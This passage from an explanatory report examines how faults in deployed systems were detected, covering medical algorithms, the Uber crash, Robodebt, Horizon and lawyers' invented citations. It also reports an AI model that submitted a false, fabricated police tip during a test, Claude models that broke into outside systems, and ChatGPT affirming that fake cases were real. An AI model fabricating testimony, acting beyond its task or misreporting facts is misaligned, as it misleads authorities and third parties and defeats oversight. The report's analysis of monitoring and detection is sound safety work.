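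The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence for it comes largely from other kinds of automation, short studies and users' own accounts. None of it measures how well the same people catch agents' errors over a long period. The Norwegian results also give some reason to think that any loss may not last.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rest breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output. They also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Disagreement could fall because the reviewer has stopped paying attention or because the agent has improved. Their proposal to plant known errors in the agent's work would help to distinguish these cases, because an attentive reviewer should still catch those errors even if the agent has improved.

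## How faults in deployed systems came to light

Accounts of how real faults came to light can show who had the evidence, who understood it and how long that took. Nobody knows how many real faults there were, so the accounts cannot give the share that people detected. An organisation can measure that share for errors it plants in its system's work, because it knows how many it planted.

| Case | Who first had evidence | Who recognised the fault | How long it took | What exposed it |
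|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care score | The maker and its customers, in their own records | Researchers | At least four years | A comparison of scores with patients' illnesses |
| US sepsis alarm | Hospitals, in their own records | Researchers at one hospital | About two and a half years from the first data | A comparison of alarms with diagnoses |
| Uber test car | The operator, who could see the road | Nobody in time | Seconds were available | A fatal crash |
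| Robodebt, Australia | Government lawyers, then benefit recipients | A tribunal member | Three years from launch to withdrawal | A court case |
| Horizon, UK | Branch managers and the software's maker | Branch managers, and much later a judge | About 20 years | A lawsuit by 555 people |
| False police tip | Anthropic, in its test logs | Anthropic | 72 days | A look through the logs |
| Invented court citations, New York | The lawyer who filed them | The opposing lawyers | Two weeks | An attempt to look them up |

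### Audits that compare decisions with outcomes

US health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs, who then get extra help such as more nursing time. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and the program gave them lower scores.

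A doctor could hardly have noticed this fault from one patient, because the score might have predicted that patient's costs correctly. To see it, someone had to compare many patients with the same score and count their illnesses. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

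Doctors had a say in who finally joined the programme, but their choices undid only a small part of the bias. The company that made the software had all the data it needed to find the fault, but seems not to have looked for it until the researchers made contact. It then repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result.

Hundreds of US hospitals had a sepsis alarm, a model from the software company Epic that was meant to predict this life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the alarm worked by comparing its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

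The model had an AUROC of 0.63 for distinguishing hospital stays with sepsis from those without, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alarm threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model flagged 843 of the stays with sepsis and missed 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so about seven in eight alarms were false.

HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the records from December 2018 to October 2019, which works out to five missed cases a day across the hospital. Even at that rate, they were easy to overlook because they were scattered over many wards and shifts, and a patient the model missed looks like any other patient for whom no alarm sounds. Doctors who found the sepsis themselves had no particular reason to check whether the model had flagged it.

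Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but objects that it defines sepsis by billing codes alone, a definition he considers imprecise and of little meaning to patients. The choice of measure also mattered for the health-care score, which predicted costs well and would have passed an audit that checked it against costs.

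The same sepsis model later developed a fault that people noticed much faster. In spring 2020, COVID-19 filled hospitals with feverish, breathless patients, and the share of patients who set off the alarm rose from 9% to 21% across 24 US hospitals. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarm off that April. A flood of alarms interrupts people, but missed cases do not, so it took a research project to count them.

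Many US hospitals do not test the accuracy of their predictive models on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. A hospital that tested a model only once, before switching it on, could presumably say yes, but that test would not detect a model that worked well for eight months and then deteriorated.

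### An operator who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The operator had been on the road for about 19 minutes, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

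The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. The operator was looking down at a phone for most of that time and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. As in the flight simulators, the evidence was easy to see and took no expertise to understand.

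The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, which researchers had documented in laboratory experiments 25 years earlier. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators as they drove, and managers could have seen that some were not watching the road, but they rarely looked at the recordings.

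There was also evidence about the system as a whole. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mentions 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions that other drivers may well have caused, so the number alone doesn't prove that the software was dangerous. Arizona's authorities told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. At least one person at Uber had seen the larger problem but could not get it fixed before the crash. In December 2018, The Information reported that a manager in the self-driving unit had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and that operators were poorly vetted and trained.

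### Errors that the people affected reported

Robodebt applied a fixed formula and Horizon was accounting software with bugs, and neither involved machine learning. They are relevant because people noticed the wrong outputs early and reported them, but were not believed. Being better at detecting errors would not have helped these people, and nothing about machine learning would make an institution more willing to listen.

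Robodebt made the simple mistake of spreading a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The tax office had a record of $26,000 for the year, so the person appeared to have earned an undeclared $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded money back, and the person had to find old payslips and prove the debt wrong.

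Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. From 2016, recipients could see that their own figures were wrong. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and other recipients could not learn of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government conceded only in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court.

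The faults in Horizon took far longer to come to light. The Post Office introduced the software, built by Fujitsu, in 1999 to do the accounts of its branches. Subpostmasters ran many of these branches as small businesses and had to make good any losses. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing. A subpostmaster who had counted the till carefully knew that something was wrong, but an unexplained shortfall could also mean theft or a careless assistant, and the Post Office assumed that the software was right. English courts did too, since the law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The subpostmasters had no access to the evidence that might have rebutted this presumption.

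The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, or about 60 a year. Most had no criminal record, and many told the same story. Each subpostmaster saw only one branch, but the Post Office could see all of them and could have asked why so many subpostmasters appeared to have started stealing at the same time. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors in Horizon.

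The subpostmasters eventually compared their cases themselves. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their accounts in 2009, other subpostmasters recognised their own experience in them, and they formed a campaign group. After 555 of them had sued, a High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that the official inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that senior and more junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) treats what the executives knew, and when, as a separate topic. People who did not know had failed to detect the fault, while those who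 knew had detected it and done nothing, which better displays or training would not fix. On the day the first volume came out, the Post Office (2025) issued a statement in which its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

A similar fault in a machine-learning system might be harder to prove. Horizon's bugs were specific mistakes that an engineer could trace, and Robodebt used a simple formula. A subpostmaster accused on the basis of a fraud-detection model would probably need other people's data to show that the model was wrong about people like them in general. But institutions may be readier to accept that an AI system makes mistakes than the Post Office was to doubt its accounts.

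### A false tip that nobody read

The AI company Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July 2026, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The model's instructions had forbidden purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

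The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The police called the delay unacceptable.

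No detective saw the tip, though one who read it next to the web page might have wondered what description the witness meant. Apparently nobody at Anthropic was watching the model's actions on live websites as they happened. The only safeguard that worked was a spam filter, which was not designed to catch AI errors and might as easily have let the tip through. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and the other cases it disclosed as minimal. The company has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

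AI systems can now produce more records than people can monitor by reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, including one of a break-in from January. Staff found these only in August, while collecting files for METR, an outside evaluator.

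Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would have needed roughly 80 years of full-time work. The wider search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is mildly reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and its designers already knew what those four looked like. As a reviewer, Claude might also excuse the same behaviour that Claude models got wrong in the first place.

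### Court citations that do not exist

Lawyers who use chatbots for research have repeatedly filed documents that cite cases the chatbot made up. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York, and on 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several such cases, which one of them had got from ChatGPT. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

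Two weeks is quick compared with the other faults here, because anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute, and the opposing side has both a reason to check and a right to be heard. No one who read the police tip had either a reason to check it or a right to be heard. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram has plenty of reason to check it, but no database that gives the answer.

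Courts do not always catch invented cases themselves. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two non-existent cases, and the trial judge, who was supposed to catch such errors, signed it. The wife's side pointed this out on appeal, and the appeals court threw out the order.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. It had more than 500 cases by November 2025, and Charlotin was adding several a day, so the total must be much higher now. The database was not designed to measure what share of invented citations goes unnoticed, and it cannot be used to do so, because every entry is a case in which somebody, usually a judge or an opponent, noticed.

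### What the records leave out

All of these accounts omit faults that nobody has found, which makes people look better at detection than they are. They also omit most errors that someone caught in time, which has the opposite effect. A lawyer who deletes a chatbot's false citations before filing leaves no record. A test driver who brakes a second before the software would have hit something also leaves none, unless the company logs the event and publishes the log. We don't know which omission is larger, so we can't tell from these cases how often overseers succeed.

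These cases also give a misleading picture of how quickly faults are found. A fault that began in 2026 can be on record by December 2026 only if someone found it within months, and any recent faults that will take 20 years to surface are still hidden. The difference between Horizon's 20 years and the 72 days of the police tip is therefore not good evidence that organisations now find faults sooner. A fair comparison would need faults of the same age, and there are hardly any old ones yet for AI agents.

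Publicity distorts the sample further. Federal investigators examined the Uber crash because a woman died, and Horizon got a public inquiry after hundreds of people had fought for one. A program that sent slightly too few patients for a follow-up scan would probably prompt neither kind of investigation, even if it did more harm in total. Obermeyer and colleagues found a less visible fault of this kind only because they had both the scores and the medical records, which most outside researchers can't get.
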